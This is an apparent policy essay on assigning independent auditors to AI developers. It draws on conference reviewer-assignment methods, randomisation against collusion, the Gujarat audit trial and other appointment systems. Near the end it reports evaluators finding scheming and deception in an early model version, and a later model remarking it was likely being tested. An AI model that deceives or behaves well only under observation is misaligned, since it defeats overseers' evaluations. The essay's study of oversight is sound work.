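Government staff could step in sooner where an institute already has the right experts. The body could include them in the program as another auditor, with their own load cap and a penalty on assigning them so that they stay in reserve. To fill an urgent gap, I would use them first, waive a conflict only if they were unavailable, and recruit for the following year.

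### Keeping a record of the choice

The program also helps the body explain its decisions. If Y asks why it got D instead of A in the example without conflicts, the body can answer that moving A would lower the total by a point and leave W or X with a weaker team. An official who overrides the result can see what would be lost and write down why the change is justified.

But such a record would be easy to manipulate. Kobren and colleagues describe how program chairs review an assignment, adjust the scores or force particular pairs, and run the software again. An official could do the same until the software assigned a favoured auditor, then present the last run as the neutral result. The body should therefore save the scores, conflicts and caps before the first run, and log every later change with its reason.

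The log should also include the assignments that scored just below the best one. In the example without conflicts, the best assignment scores 61 and four others score 60. A panel's scores could easily be wrong by more than one point, so the body could defend any of those four about as well as the best one.

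## Randomising the assignment to resist manipulation

If an assigning body always chooses the assignment with the highest total fit score, anyone who can estimate the scores can predict the result, and changing a score may change the result. Conferences have had this problem with reviewers for years, and their main defence is to leave part of the assignment to chance. This reduces fit only slightly because most papers have many suitable reviewers, but AI developers have far fewer suitable auditors.

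### How people manipulate paper assignments

The simplest way to manipulate an assignment is through bids. Two researchers bid on each other's papers and write favourable reviews if the software pairs them up. Littman's *Collusion Rings Threaten the Integrity of Computer Science Research* describes larger groups doing the same. A reviewer can also bid on a rival's paper to reject it. *Making Paper Reviewing Robust to Bid Manipulation Attacks* (2021) showed in experiments that a reviewer could use dishonest bids to get assigned a friend's or rival's paper, even when it was outside her field.

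Abolishing bids would not solve the problem. Hsieh, Raghunathan and Shah (2024) showed in *Vulnerability of Text-Matching in ML/AI Conference Reviewer Assignments to Collusions* that colluding reviewers and authors can also exploit the text scores by making a reviewer's past work look like a closer match for the paper. Hsieh and colleagues found that this works less well if reviewers must list more of their past papers, or if the software averages the similarity over those papers instead of using the closest one.

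Colluders used to be mostly colleagues and co-authors, whom conflict-of-interest software can sometimes catch. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (Xing and Brian, 2026) describes strangers who find each other through public posts on social platforms. They have never shared an employer or written a paper together, so the software finds no tie between them.

AAAI (2026) told its members in August that it had received reports and evidence of such pacts for its 2027 conference. Its software will now block two people from reviewing each other's papers if both bid to do so. It will heavily penalise other reciprocal pairings, and the organisers will check the reviews from any that remain. Offenders may have their papers rejected or be banned for several years.

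A ban on reciprocal pairs does not stop a ring of three, in which each person reviews the next one's paper. Organisers also struggle to spot rings from the bids alone, because honest experts bid on papers in their own field too. According to Xing and Brian, *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding* (Jecmen, Shah and colleagues, 2024) found that most standard fraud detectors fail once colluders mix dishonest bids with ordinary ones.

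### Capping the chance of each pair

In *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments*, Steven Jecmen and colleagues proposed a defence that does not require identifying the colluders. The organisers set a cap, *q*, on the probability that any given reviewer gets any given paper. If *q* is 0.5, a dishonest reviewer has at most an even chance of getting the paper she wants, however she manipulates her score.

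The method has two steps. The software first solves the same linear program as before, except that each *x*ᵢⱼ is now a probability between 0 and *q*. It therefore maximises the expected total score.

The software then draws an actual assignment according to those probabilities. Drawing each pair separately would give some papers too many reviewers and others too few, so the software removes the fractions with linked swaps, as in the standard program, but chooses the direction of each swap at random. Suppose reviewer 1 has a 0.3 chance of paper P and a 0.7 chance of paper Q, while reviewer 2 has the opposite chances. With probability 0.3 the software gives P to reviewer 1 and Q to reviewer 2, and otherwise it does the reverse. Each reviewer gets one paper, and each pair keeps its intended probability.

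Jecmen and colleagues tested this on data reconstructed from the ICLR 2018 conference, with 911 papers and 2,435 reviewers. A cap of 0.5 kept 90.8% of the best possible total score. They also simulated a reviewer who bid for one target paper and against all the others. Under the standard method, the reviewer with the eighth-best text score for a paper never got it without bidding, but could guarantee getting it by bidding dishonestly. Dishonest bidding gave even the hundredth-best reviewer more than a one-in-four chance. With the cap, no reviewer had more than a 50% chance of getting the target paper.

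The cap applies to each reviewer separately, so two colluders could each have a 50% chance of getting the same paper. If they belong to the same group, the rule described earlier prevents both from getting it. On the ICLR data, applying that rule to random groups of fifteen did not lower the score any further.

### Spreading the chances more widely

The capped program can return an assignment that is less random than another with the same expected score. *A One-Size-Fits-All Approach to Improving Randomness in Paper Assignment* (Xu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of three papers that each need one review and three reviewers who suit them equally well. With a cap of 0.5, the program may give each paper two possible reviewers, at 50% each. Giving each paper all three, at a third each, would be harder to manipulate, but the program maximises only the expected score, which is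 the same either way.

Their method, perturbed maximisation, leads the program to spread probability across reviewers by making each extra bit of probability count slightly less than the last. One version replaces each probability *x* in the total with *x* − 0.1*x*². If two reviewers both score 1 for a paper that needs one review, assigning one of them with certainty adds 0.9 to the total, while giving each an even chance adds 2 × (0.5 − 0.025) = 0.95. Ignoring the caps, the method splits a place when the second reviewer's score is more than 80% of the first's, because the last bit of probability counts only 0.8 times as much as the first. According to Cui and colleagues, NeurIPS used this version in 2024 and 2025.

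Cui and colleagues' January 2026 framework combines randomisation with penalties. An assignment loses points if two people who bid on each other's papers are both assigned them, or if past co-authors review the same paper. On artificial data for 20,000 papers, the standard method produced 86 reciprocal pairs and their framework produced one. Randomising alone did not reduce the number, as the basic capped method also produced 86 and perturbed maximisation produced 117. All these tests used a cap of 0.9, which would still let a determined colluder succeed nine times in ten.

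The penalties also worked at a real conference. *Improving Robustness in Paper–Reviewer Assignment for AAAI 2026* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports results for the first round, which had 22,495 papers and 24,854 reviewers. The standard method would have created 950 reciprocal pairs among people who had bid on each other's papers. The new method created none and kept 97.2% of the best possible score. Nobody knows how many of the 950 would have been dishonest. AAAI received reports of bidding pacts the following summer, which suggests that some people still expected such pacts to work.

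### Two simulations of collusive bidding

Two studies from September 2026 simulated whole conferences to measure how much collusion achieves. In *CABAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), language models played 140 reviewers of 100 invented papers. Each simulation ran once with everyone honest and once with some of the authors colluding in groups of two or three. Group members got to review 72–77% of the papers they targeted when they colluded, compared with 28–30% of the same papers when they were honest. When colluding, they also scored those papers about two points higher, on a ten-point scale, than the honest reviewers did.

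The rise may be larger than at a real conference because bids had an unusually strong influence. The strongest bid added 4 to a pair's score, while the match in expertise could add at most 1. Zhou and colleagues tested ways of detecting the colluders but did not test randomisation. One detector flagged 89 reviewers to find 16 of the 18 colluders. A stricter one flagged about four reviewers, roughly three of whom were colluders, and missed the other colluders.

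Xing and Brian tested defences in a simulation with 6,000 papers and 9,000 reviewers, 5% of whom colluded. With no defence, the attack that combined several kinds of manipulation got a colluder assigned to the target paper 67.3% of the time. Banning reciprocal pairs reduced this only to 66.5%. Capping probabilities reduced it to 31.1%, and honest reviewers' papers still matched their expertise at 96.8% of the best possible level. No detector did well. The best scored 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed colluders and false accusations.

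They also explain why random assignment might discourage strangers from colluding at all. A colluder who is assigned her partner's paper gains nothing directly from reviewing it dishonestly, which takes effort and is risky. The favour she wants depends on what her partner does, so a one-off deal should collapse. Deals survive because conferences recur every few months and authors see their own reviews, so colluders can drop a partner who doesn't deliver.

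Colluders cannot see each other's bids, however, so a partner who never gets the paper may have been unlucky or may never have bid. Without randomisation, colluders in the model can drop a partner after three to five misses in a row, long enough to spare most honest partners but short enough to deter cheats. With randomisation, they would have to wait for seven misses to be equally fair to unlucky partners, but waiting for more than five would no longer deter cheating. Xing and Brian therefore advise conferences to publish the cap, so that colluders know a miss is weak evidence of cheating. The numbers depend on guesses about the value of a good review and the penalty for being caught, which no conference has measured.

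### Who would try to manipulate an audit assignment

An auditor may want a particular developer as a client because the developer pays well or could offer jobs to the auditor's staff. To get that assignment, the auditor could exaggerate its skills, or accept ties to other developers so that it is eligible only for the one it wants. But some ways of raising an auditor's match score are legitimate. An auditor that hires a virologist to win a biology audit will also do that audit better.

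A developer has more money to spend on influence and, under a predictable system, knows where to spend it. If W is confident that A and B will audit it next year, it can offer both research grants and early access to its models. Suppose instead that the assigning body draws two auditors at random from four. If W has won over two of the four, it has a one in six chance of getting both, but a five in six chance of getting at least one. The draw therefore protects the second opinion much better than it keeps out friendly auditors.

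W could also try to win over all four auditors. An author in peer review can hardly befriend thousands of reviewers, but a large AI company could easily afford four research grants. Randomisation would therefore not replace the rule that auditors need permission before accepting anything new from a developer.

A developer might also object to an auditor it expects to be strict. If it can do so after the draw without giving a reason, randomisation loses most of its protective effect. A strict auditor with a 50% chance of selection has no chance if the developer can reject it and ask for another draw. The body should hear objections before the draw, require evidence of a conflict, and refuse to draw again merely because the developer dislikes the result.

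### What a small pool allows

If an audit needs *k* auditors, their probabilities must add up to *k*. None of them can exceed *q*, so *n* eligible auditors can supply at most *nq*. The audit therefore needs

*n* ≥ *k*/*q*.

Assigning two auditors under a cap of 0.5 requires at least four eligible auditors. In tests by Jecmen and colleagues, a cap of 0.1 left one small conference with no feasible assignment for the same reason. Each paper needed three reviewers, but with 24 reviewers the cap allowed only 24 × 0.1 = 2.4 per paper.

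Rearranging the formula gives the lowest possible cap, *k*/*n*.

| Eligible auditors | Lowest cap if the audit needs one | Lowest cap if it needs two |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | 33% | 67% |
| 4 | 25% | 50% |
| 5 | 20% | 40% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 25% |

In the worked example, if A, B and C all have conflicts with W, only D and E are left. W needs both, so no probability cap below 1 is feasible. Strict conflict rules that shrink the eligible pool also make the assignment easier to predict. Even if each audit has enough eligible auditors, a cap may be infeasible when several audits need time from the same few auditors.

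At the lowest possible cap on each auditor's chance of selection, every eligible auditor has the same chance and the fit scores no longer matter. With three biology teams and two places to fill, a cap of 67% would give the best team the same chance as the worst. A minimum standard for each skill is therefore essential before any draw.

The cost is easiest to see in the example without conflicts, where the five auditors are eligible for all four developers.

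| Cap | Best expected total | Share of the unrestricted best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no randomisation needed) | 61 | 100% |
| 0.75 | 58.25 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 53 | 87% |
| 0.4 | 48 | 79% |

With a cap of 0.5, each developer's four best auditors have a 50% chance of being assigned to it, and the fifth has none. W's expected score is half of 9 + 8 + 7 + 5, or 14.5, instead of the 17 it would get from A and B. The four developers' expected scores total 14.5 + 14 + 13.5 + 11 = 53. A single coin toss could produce these probabilities.

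| Toss | W | X | Y | Z | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | A, C | B, E | A, D | B, D | 54 |
| Tails | B, D | A, C | B, C | A, E | 52 |

A and B never work on the same audit under the randomised assignment, so a rule keeping them apart would lose no further points. Without randomisation, that rule reduces the total by three points.

The same cap lowered the score by 9% in the ICLR data, compared with 13% here. The figures come from different kinds of scores, but a small pool tends to lose more because the fourth-best auditor may be much worse than the second-best. For an audit where missing a danger could be catastrophic, a cap of 0.75 may be a better compromise, or the body could choose one team for its skill and draw only the other at random.

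The cap can differ between pairs. Jecmen and colleagues suggest a lower cap where a reviewer and author have worked together before. For W, the body could cap D and E at 0.7 each and three auditors with weak ties at 0.2 each. These caps add up to 2, exactly the number of auditors W needs. A lower cap would be reasonable if an auditor's tie to W is an old research project, but not if the auditor holds shares in W, because the draw would sometimes still pick that auditor.

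### Unpredictable draws and verifiable draws

A random draw can make the assignment hard to predict and can let outsiders check that nobody fixed the result, but a procedure may do one without the other. If an official makes the draw privately, developers cannot predict the outcome, but nobody else can tell whether she repeated it until her favourite came up. An auditor with a 50% chance in each draw would come up at least once in four draws 94% of the time. With a published rota, anyone can check that the body followed it, but developers know years ahead which auditor is coming.

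To make the assignment unpredictable beforehand and checkable afterwards, the assigning body would have to fix everything except the random numbers in advance. It would settle the eligible pairs, the probabilities and the software, then name a future public source of random numbers that it could not control, such as a particular state lottery draw. After the draw, anyone with the same inputs could run the software and check that it gave the same assignment. The body would also have to announce the time of the draw beforehand, so it could not wait for numbers it liked.

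If the body published the individual probabilities before the draw, W would learn which four auditors to cultivate. The body could instead publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file, and release the contents after the draw. It could still announce the overall cap in advance, as Xing and Brian recommend for conferences. If the file contained confidential scores, an independent inspector could check it in place of the public.

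Researchers have already randomly assigned paid pollution auditors in a trial in Gujarat, India. Recording the assignment probabilities would also help a body assigning auditors to AI developers measure later whether its fit scores predict good audits.

### Ties that form after the draw

Jecmen and colleagues note that their method does not stop reviewers from making a deal after they receive each other's papers. This is a fairly small gap for conferences, because reviews take weeks and authors normally don't know who their reviewers are. But an auditor may work with a developer's staff for a year or more, and the developer knows who the auditor is from the first day. Random assignment makes it harder for a developer to arrange a friendly auditor in advance, but it doesn't stop the developer from winning the auditor over during the engagement.

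More frequent draws would shorten that time, but as with any other rotation, the new auditors would need time to learn. If the body replaces one of two teams at a time, it could draw each new team at random. It could also draw a third team at short notice to repeat a few important tests. The developer would have little time to win that team over, and the regular auditors would know that someone might check their findings.

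Making it uncertain whether an auditor will stay could also help. In Xing and Brian's model, collusion lasts only if the partners expect to deal with each other again. If a partner loses 60% as much by doing a favour as they gain from the return favour, collusion needs at least a 60% chance of another round, even between partners who are happy to wait. By the same reasoning, an auditor with an even chance of being replaced next year would have less to gain from being lenient now. But a developer could still reward the auditor's staff with jobs, which do not depend on the next draw, so the body would also need its rules on reporting job offers and on moving to the developer after an audit.

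## Who appoints and who pays the auditor

A matching system is only useful if someone has the authority to enforce its assignments. A program chair has that authority because authors want to publish at the conference, and they can't if they withdraw their papers to avoid the assigned reviewers. AI developers can mostly sell their models without anyone's approval, so a body that assigns auditors would need the backing of a law, or of an agreement that developers had signed and could not easily leave.

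The accord that developers reached with the White House in September 2026 calls for outside auditors but does not define who qualifies or what independence requires, as Avani Desai, who runs a firm that sells such assessments, points out in *Schellman CEO* (2026). President Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Such a board could in principle assign auditors, but so far the companies have agreed only to hire their own.

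Regulators in other fields have stopped letting companies choose their own auditors, and one regulator helped test this change in a randomised trial.

### The Gujarat trial

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factories hired and paid the auditors themselves. The state's pollution board recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off any that filed false reports. A team could audit at most fifteen plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row. Auditors and plants told researchers that even with this licensing, load cap and rotation, a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200). A proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees.

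Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different arrangement in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, and they randomly chose 233 of them for a treatment with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
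- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Plants outside the treatment reported paying about 24,000 on average.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

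The researchers assigned plants to each audit firm in proportion to its number of certified teams. They did not need fit scores, because any certified firm could take the same standard readings at any plant. Frontier AI auditors are much less interchangeable.

The old system was as bad as the researchers had been told. At plants that chose their own auditors, the auditors reported 7% of readings for airborne particles as over the legal limit, while 59% of the repeat readings were over it. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The treatment reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, but did not end them. In the treatment group, 39% of auditors' particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

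Some audit firms worked for both groups of plants at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned to them. So the treatment changed how firms behaved, rather than just bringing in more honest ones. A better fit score may not produce honest audits, because the terms of the job may matter more.

Average pollution in the treatment group also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because the dirtiest plants released less water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the control group account for part of this difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues explain that the board kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to fear from an honest report. In the year before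 the trial, the board had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the plants. Honest audits would probably change AI developers' behavior less if no regulator could act on them.

### What the trial does and does not test

The researchers tested the four parts only as a package because the sample was too small to test each one separately. The trial therefore does not show that random assignment works by itself, though people sometimes cite it as proof. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without repeat readings, a plant could pay its assigned auditor a bribe on top of the higher fee. If plants still chose their auditors, repeat readings would be a weak deterrent, because a reputation for leniency would still win clients. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of the audit.

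The evidence on the bonus for accuracy is weaker. The pollution that auditors reported at plants in the treatment group fell throughout the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just as the bonus began. The researchers did not randomise the bonus's timing, so some other change at the new year could explain the jump.

*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a separate report for one of the trial's funders, describes how the researchers also tested more frequent government inspections. Doubling inspections from about two a year to four led to more citations for violations, but it did not significantly reduce pollution in a preliminary analysis. The researchers attribute the lack of a significant reduction to the several steps that still remained between an inspection and a penalty.

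Gujarat adopted much of the package. The board approved changes in 2012 and in January 2015 issued a revised scheme that cited the study. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, a press release from the economists' research network, says the new rules require random assignment and a second check on auditors' work. The board also agreed to pay auditors a fee set in advance, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*.

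The old audits in Gujarat were so poor that almost any serious reform might have improved them. Nobody suggests that METR or Apollo Research invents its measurements. An AI auditor under pressure is more likely to accept a narrow scope or describe an ambiguous result favorably. Repeating the test would often reveal neither problem, so the 80% figure is a poor guide to how much central appointment would help.

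### Regulators that appoint auditors every year

South Korea runs central appointment on a much larger scale. Under a system introduced in 2019, a company chooses its own financial auditor for six years and the regulator then appoints one for the next three, as Kim and Kim explain. The regulator ranks companies by their assets and gives accounting firms points based largely on the number and experience of their accountants. In the basic version of the rule, it divides each firm's points by one plus the number of companies already assigned to it, and gives the next company to the firm with the highest result. A firm with 300 points therefore gets about three companies for every one that goes to a firm with 100. This distributes audits by capacity but takes little account of expertise in a company's line of business. A company can ask for a different firm if the appointed one has a conflict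 of interest.

The company still pays, and it must agree on a fee with a firm it cannot refuse. A survey by the companies' own association, reported in Asia Economy's *"Excessive Corporate Burden"... Auditor Designation System Undergoes Overhaul After 4 Years*, found that the average audit fee for listed companies rose from 125 million won in 2017 to 283 million in 2021. The same reform also set standard audit hours and stricter rules on internal controls, so appointment explains only part of the rise. But companies complained about appointed firms' fees in particular, and a vice chairman of the financial regulator acknowledged criticism that auditors were taking the higher fees and neglecting quality. Gujarat prevented overcharging by fixing the fee. Duflo and colleagues point out that an auditor whom a plant cannot dismiss could otherwise charge as much as the plant would pay to avoid a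 bad report.

Researchers disagree about whether Korean audits improved. Kim and Kim found that appointment was associated with better financial reporting, measured by how much companies smoothed their earnings from year to year. *주기적 감사인 지정기업과 자유수임 기업의 감사품질 및 지정기간 종료의 효과* compared companies with appointed auditors to other companies before and after the change, and also found an improvement. But *주기적 지정제도의 3년간 성과에 관한 연구*, which covers appointments from 2020 to 2022, found that audit quality fell on average and rose only at companies that had kept the same auditor for six years or more.

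That exception suggests that much of the benefit comes from ending long relationships. Korean companies make a similar argument in Asia Economy's *Accounting Association Also Raises Need to Ease Designated Audit*. One measure of quality improved in the year before the regulator's appointee arrived, when the outgoing auditor knew that a successor might soon review its work. If the companies are right, requiring them to change auditors would work as well as having a regulator choose the new one. The measure is also disputable, because it tracks how much of a company's profit depends on accounting judgement, and an overcautious auditor can reduce that without being more accurate.

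In 2023 the regulator considered extending the period of free choice from six years to nine, or shortening the period of appointment from three years to two, but kept the original terms.

In England, local councils and police and fire authorities can let a nonprofit company, Public Sector Audit Appointments (PSAA), appoint their auditors, and almost all of them do. PSAA buys audits in bulk by inviting firms to bid for shares of the market. It then allocates firms to councils, trying to balance each firm's workload, and consults each council before making the appointment. A council can object on the grounds that a firm is not independent, but not merely because it would prefer another. PSAA also sets the fees, collects them from the councils and pays the firms.

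PSAA had solved the problem of who chooses the auditor, but there were still too few auditors to do the work. The bidding for audits from 2018 cut standard fees by 23%. In a 2020 review commissioned by the government, Tony Redmond concluded that fees were at least 25% too low for the work and that auditors had missed the deadline on 40% of the 2018–19 audits. For the 2022–23 accounts, only five of 467 bodies published audited accounts on time. Low fees were one cause of the delays, but firms were also short of experienced staff, and accounting rules and inspections had become more demanding. PSAA expected its next round of contracts to raise total fees by about 150%. In December 2024 the government announced a new Local Audit Office to take over the appointments.

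In India, the Comptroller and Auditor General, the national public auditor, appoints the auditors of companies that the government controls. Accounting firms apply to join a panel and receive points for things like the number and experience of their partners, and the larger firms tend to get the larger audits. The Comptroller can instruct an appointed auditor on how to do the audit and can carry out a supplementary audit afterwards, but the company's shareholders set the fee at its general meeting. The system shows that central appointment can last for decades, but not that it improves audits, because nobody has tested the system as thoroughly as the pollution audits in Gujarat.

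| System | Who appoints | Who pays | Who sets the fee | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, before the trial | The factory | The factory | Factory and auditor | Widespread false reports |
| Gujarat trial | Researchers, at random | A central pool | Researchers, in advance | Some false reports remained |
| South Korea | The regulator, three years in nine | The company | Company and appointed auditor | Steep rise in fees |
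| England | PSAA | The council, through PSAA | PSAA, after bidding | Low fees and late audits |
| India | The public auditor | The company | The company's general meeting | Effect on quality unclear |

A body that assigns auditors to AI developers would also have to control the fee, because an auditor can overcharge a developer that cannot refuse it, and a sole buyer of audits can underpay the auditors.

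### The plan to assign credit rating agencies

The United States came close to assigning credit rating agencies centrally in 2010. Banks had packaged mortgages into securities and paid the agencies to rate them, and many top-rated securities collapsed in the financial crisis. Senator Al Franken proposed that a board under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), with a majority of investors, choose which agency gave each new security its first rating. The board could have used a lottery or considered agencies' past accuracy, but it could not have asked which agency the bank preferred. The Senate passed the amendment by 64 votes to 35.

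The negotiators who merged the Senate and House bills replaced the plan with a study. They told the SEC to set up an assignment system afterwards if it judged one necessary. SEC staff published the study in December 2012 and recommended a public discussion. The discussion took place the following May, but the SEC never set up the system.

Opponents argued that investors would take an assigned rating as the government's opinion, and that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to improve. They also doubted that the board could measure accuracy well enough to reward it, since it may take years to discover that a rating was bad. A body that assigns auditors to AI developers would face all of these objections. The last is probably more serious for AI, because the absence of a catastrophe gives little information about who audited well.

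Congress instead tightened supervision of the agencies and their rules on conflicts of interest and disclosure, and the European Union required some rotation of agencies in 2013 (Langenbucher 2026, *AI Gatekeepers*). Issuers still choose and pay the agencies. The Franken plan would also have let a bank buy further ratings from agencies it liked. An AI developer could likewise buy further audits and advertise the most favorable one, unless it also had to publish the assigned auditor's report with equal prominence.

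### Developer choice among licensed auditors

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act think developers should still choose their auditors, from a pool that the government licenses. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that an open market would attract the best people, including former AI company engineers and insurance veterans. Each IVO would build a track record, and developers would avoid slow or incompetent ones. An IVO that did biased or shoddy work could lose its licence. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a similar division of labour, in which the government sets the outcomes, competing organisations check them, and the company that builds the system does neither.

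England's experience strengthens this case. A single buyer's pricing mistake affects everybody. A developer with an incompetent auditor can replace it without waiting for the next round of contracts. Developers also know things an appointing official may not, such as which teams can work with an unusual model.

But developers may count leniency as part of a good track record. King adds that they would avoid IVOs that charged more. In Gujarat, price competition drove auditors' fees below the cost of taking the readings. Langenbucher explains that reputation may fail to keep paid checkers honest, because outsiders often cannot see that a checker has failed, and one large client can be worth more than the checker's good name. The threat of losing a licence has the same weakness, because the regulator has to discover the bad work first. Gujarat's board could strike auditors off and still received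 false reports.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the bill. Gujarat's officials believed the audits were useless and barely read them. The Commerce Department might read an IVO's reports closely, since they would cover six developers rather than several hundred factories.

If developers chose their own auditors, they would need little from a matching system. A shared list could show which auditors had conflicts and which had room for more work. The body could also offer each developer a random shortlist of three eligible auditors, which would keep some competition but would do little to stop a developer from seeking out a lenient auditor. If two of eight eligible auditors are lenient, a shortlist of three has a 64% chance (1 − 20/56) of including at least one of them.

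### Insurance in place of hired auditors

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay from the Institute for Law and AI, objects that independent verification organizations (IVOs) would typically depend for their income on the developers they certify. It proposes making developers buy liability insurance instead. An insurer also takes the developer's money, but it has to pay if the developer causes harm, so it would have its own reason to hire good auditors and listen to them.

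Insurers have improved safety in other industries. An earlier LawAI post, whose author works for an AI insurance company, describes how insurers reduce risks to offer lower premiums and limit their own losses. Car insurers, for example, pay for safety training and install devices that monitor driving.

They can do this because they have records of millions of car accidents. Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* says that frontier AI has no comparable record and that insurers lack good models of its risks. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that when insurers cover businesses that use AI, they often cannot tell which models those businesses run or whether they have the safety controls they claim. It recommends licensed IVOs to supply that information, so insurers may need independent auditors before they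 can replace the ones developers hire. Cyber insurance took about twenty years to mature and never developed good ways of checking customers' security.

Catastrophes are a harder problem, and they are the main reason for auditing frontier developers. An insurer whose policy pays out at most $1 billion loses the same amount whether the harm costs $1 billion or $100 billion, so it has no extra financial reason to prevent the larger harm.

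Under this model, insurers would choose the auditors. A matching system would have to record ties between auditors and insurers, because an auditor could come to depend on one insurer as easily as on one developer. It would also need to track audits across insurers, because otherwise several insurers might pay separate teams to do the same audit when they could have shared one.

### Public appointment and government evaluators

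The argument for public appointment is that an auditor should not owe its job to the company it examines. A public body can also send the strongest team to the most dangerous model, even if another company would pay more for that team. Stein and colleagues and the SAFE AI Act propose using government evaluators, which goes further because developers would not be paying anyone who might want their business again.

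An appointing official has interests too. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some existing evaluators have come under attack for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much of the research on AI safety. An official who distrusted the movement could remove several of the most experienced teams from the pool, and one who sympathised with it could fill the pool with teams that have such ties. Fixed terms for officials, published entry criteria and a right of appeal would make either harder.

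Neutral appointment also does not guarantee a useful audit. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the Center for Democracy and Technology, cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but was apparently too narrow in scope to change what employers did. A neutral official could have chosen the auditors without making those audits more useful.

Public appointment would use almost all of the methods borrowed from conferences: the fit scores, the load caps, the conflict list and the random draw. A government that relied on its own staff would not have to worry about revenue dependence, but it would still want a second team from outside the agency for the most dangerous tests.

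### A common fund that selects and pays

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that AI companies pay into a fund that would select and pay the auditors. The suggested contribution is 0.05% of a company's capital spending on general-purpose AI. Large companies were each spending $19 billion to $100 billion at the time, so each would have paid roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, set the entry requirements for auditors, and rotate auditors among companies after a fixed period. Auditors would have a protected way to report attempts to interfere with their work.

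Six companies paying those amounts would raise $60 million to $300 million a year. If a deeper audit costs $1 million, the 78 audits in the earlier estimate would cost $78 million, so the fund could probably afford them. It could also pay for things a developer would never buy, such as repeat tests of an auditor's findings or training for new biology teams.

Koivula and Tlaie's fund is the closest of the proposals to the Gujarat trial, although a regulator backed the trial and the fund would begin with voluntary commitments. A company that disliked a report could threaten to stop paying, and even the threat might affect which auditor the fund chose next. I would therefore want a law to fix each company's contribution for several years at a time. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, provide the initial money, which would be convenient, but the Forum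 should have no say over appointments.

They would also accept philanthropic money, which could bring back ties that the fund is meant to cut. Bak-Coleman (2026) complains in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the evaluators' own independence standard allows their donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. A fund's donors should have to declare such stakes.

The fund would need a price list and a matching system much like the one a conference uses to assign reviewers. Prices should depend on the work and be the same for every developer, or auditors would compete for the clients that paid best. England's late audits suggest that the fund should review its prices whenever auditors start turning work down.

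### Trying the models before choosing one

Brundage and colleagues want private auditors, both commercial and nonprofit, but they urge more research into payment models rather than choosing one. That is reasonable because the Korean studies disagree so much and so little is known about payment in AI auditing. However, it gives no guidance to a legislator who has to write a bill this year.

An assigning body could study how the choice of who appoints an auditor affects the audit as part of its regular work. When a release test needs two teams, the developer could choose one and the body could draw the other at random from the eligible auditors. If a common fund paid both teams the same fee and someone repeated a sample of each team's tests, the main remaining difference between the teams would be who appointed them, which the Gujarat trial could not isolate. The body would need to keep the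 teams from discussing their results until both had reported.

The answer would come slowly, because the earlier estimate gives only 36 release tests a year, and 473 factories were too few to test the parts of the Gujarat package separately. The developer's chosen team would also probably be more careful because it would know that a second team was examining the same model. Something like this seems to have happened in Gujarat, where auditors still working under the old system reported more accurately after someone had repeated their readings.

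## What a developer controls that an author does not

An author submits a complete paper, and every reviewer reads the same text. Reviewers may not have the raw data, but the author can't limit which pages they read or how long they have the paper. An AI developer decides which version of a model the auditor tests, which records and staff the auditor sees, and for how long. It often has a say in what the auditor publishes, too. A law could take away the developer's choice of auditor and still leave all of these decisions with the developer.

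### Which version, and for how long

Developers keep changing a model until shortly before release, so an auditor often tests an unfinished one. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) reports that Apollo Research tested an early version of Opus 4 and found so much scheming and deception that it advised against using that version even inside the company. Anthropic later released a different version and said, based on its own tests, that more training had largely fixed the problem.

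Apollo had even less to work with the following year. According to Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), Apollo received its first version of the model less than two weeks before the release. Apollo saw no blatant misbehaviour, but the model often remarked that it was probably in a test, so its good behaviour proved little. Better experiments would have taken too long, and Apollo declined to give a formal assessment, although few organisations are better suited to that audit.

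Developers sometimes give external auditors access to a model only after its release. TIME reported in August 2025 that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro that March before sharing it with the UK AI Security Institute.

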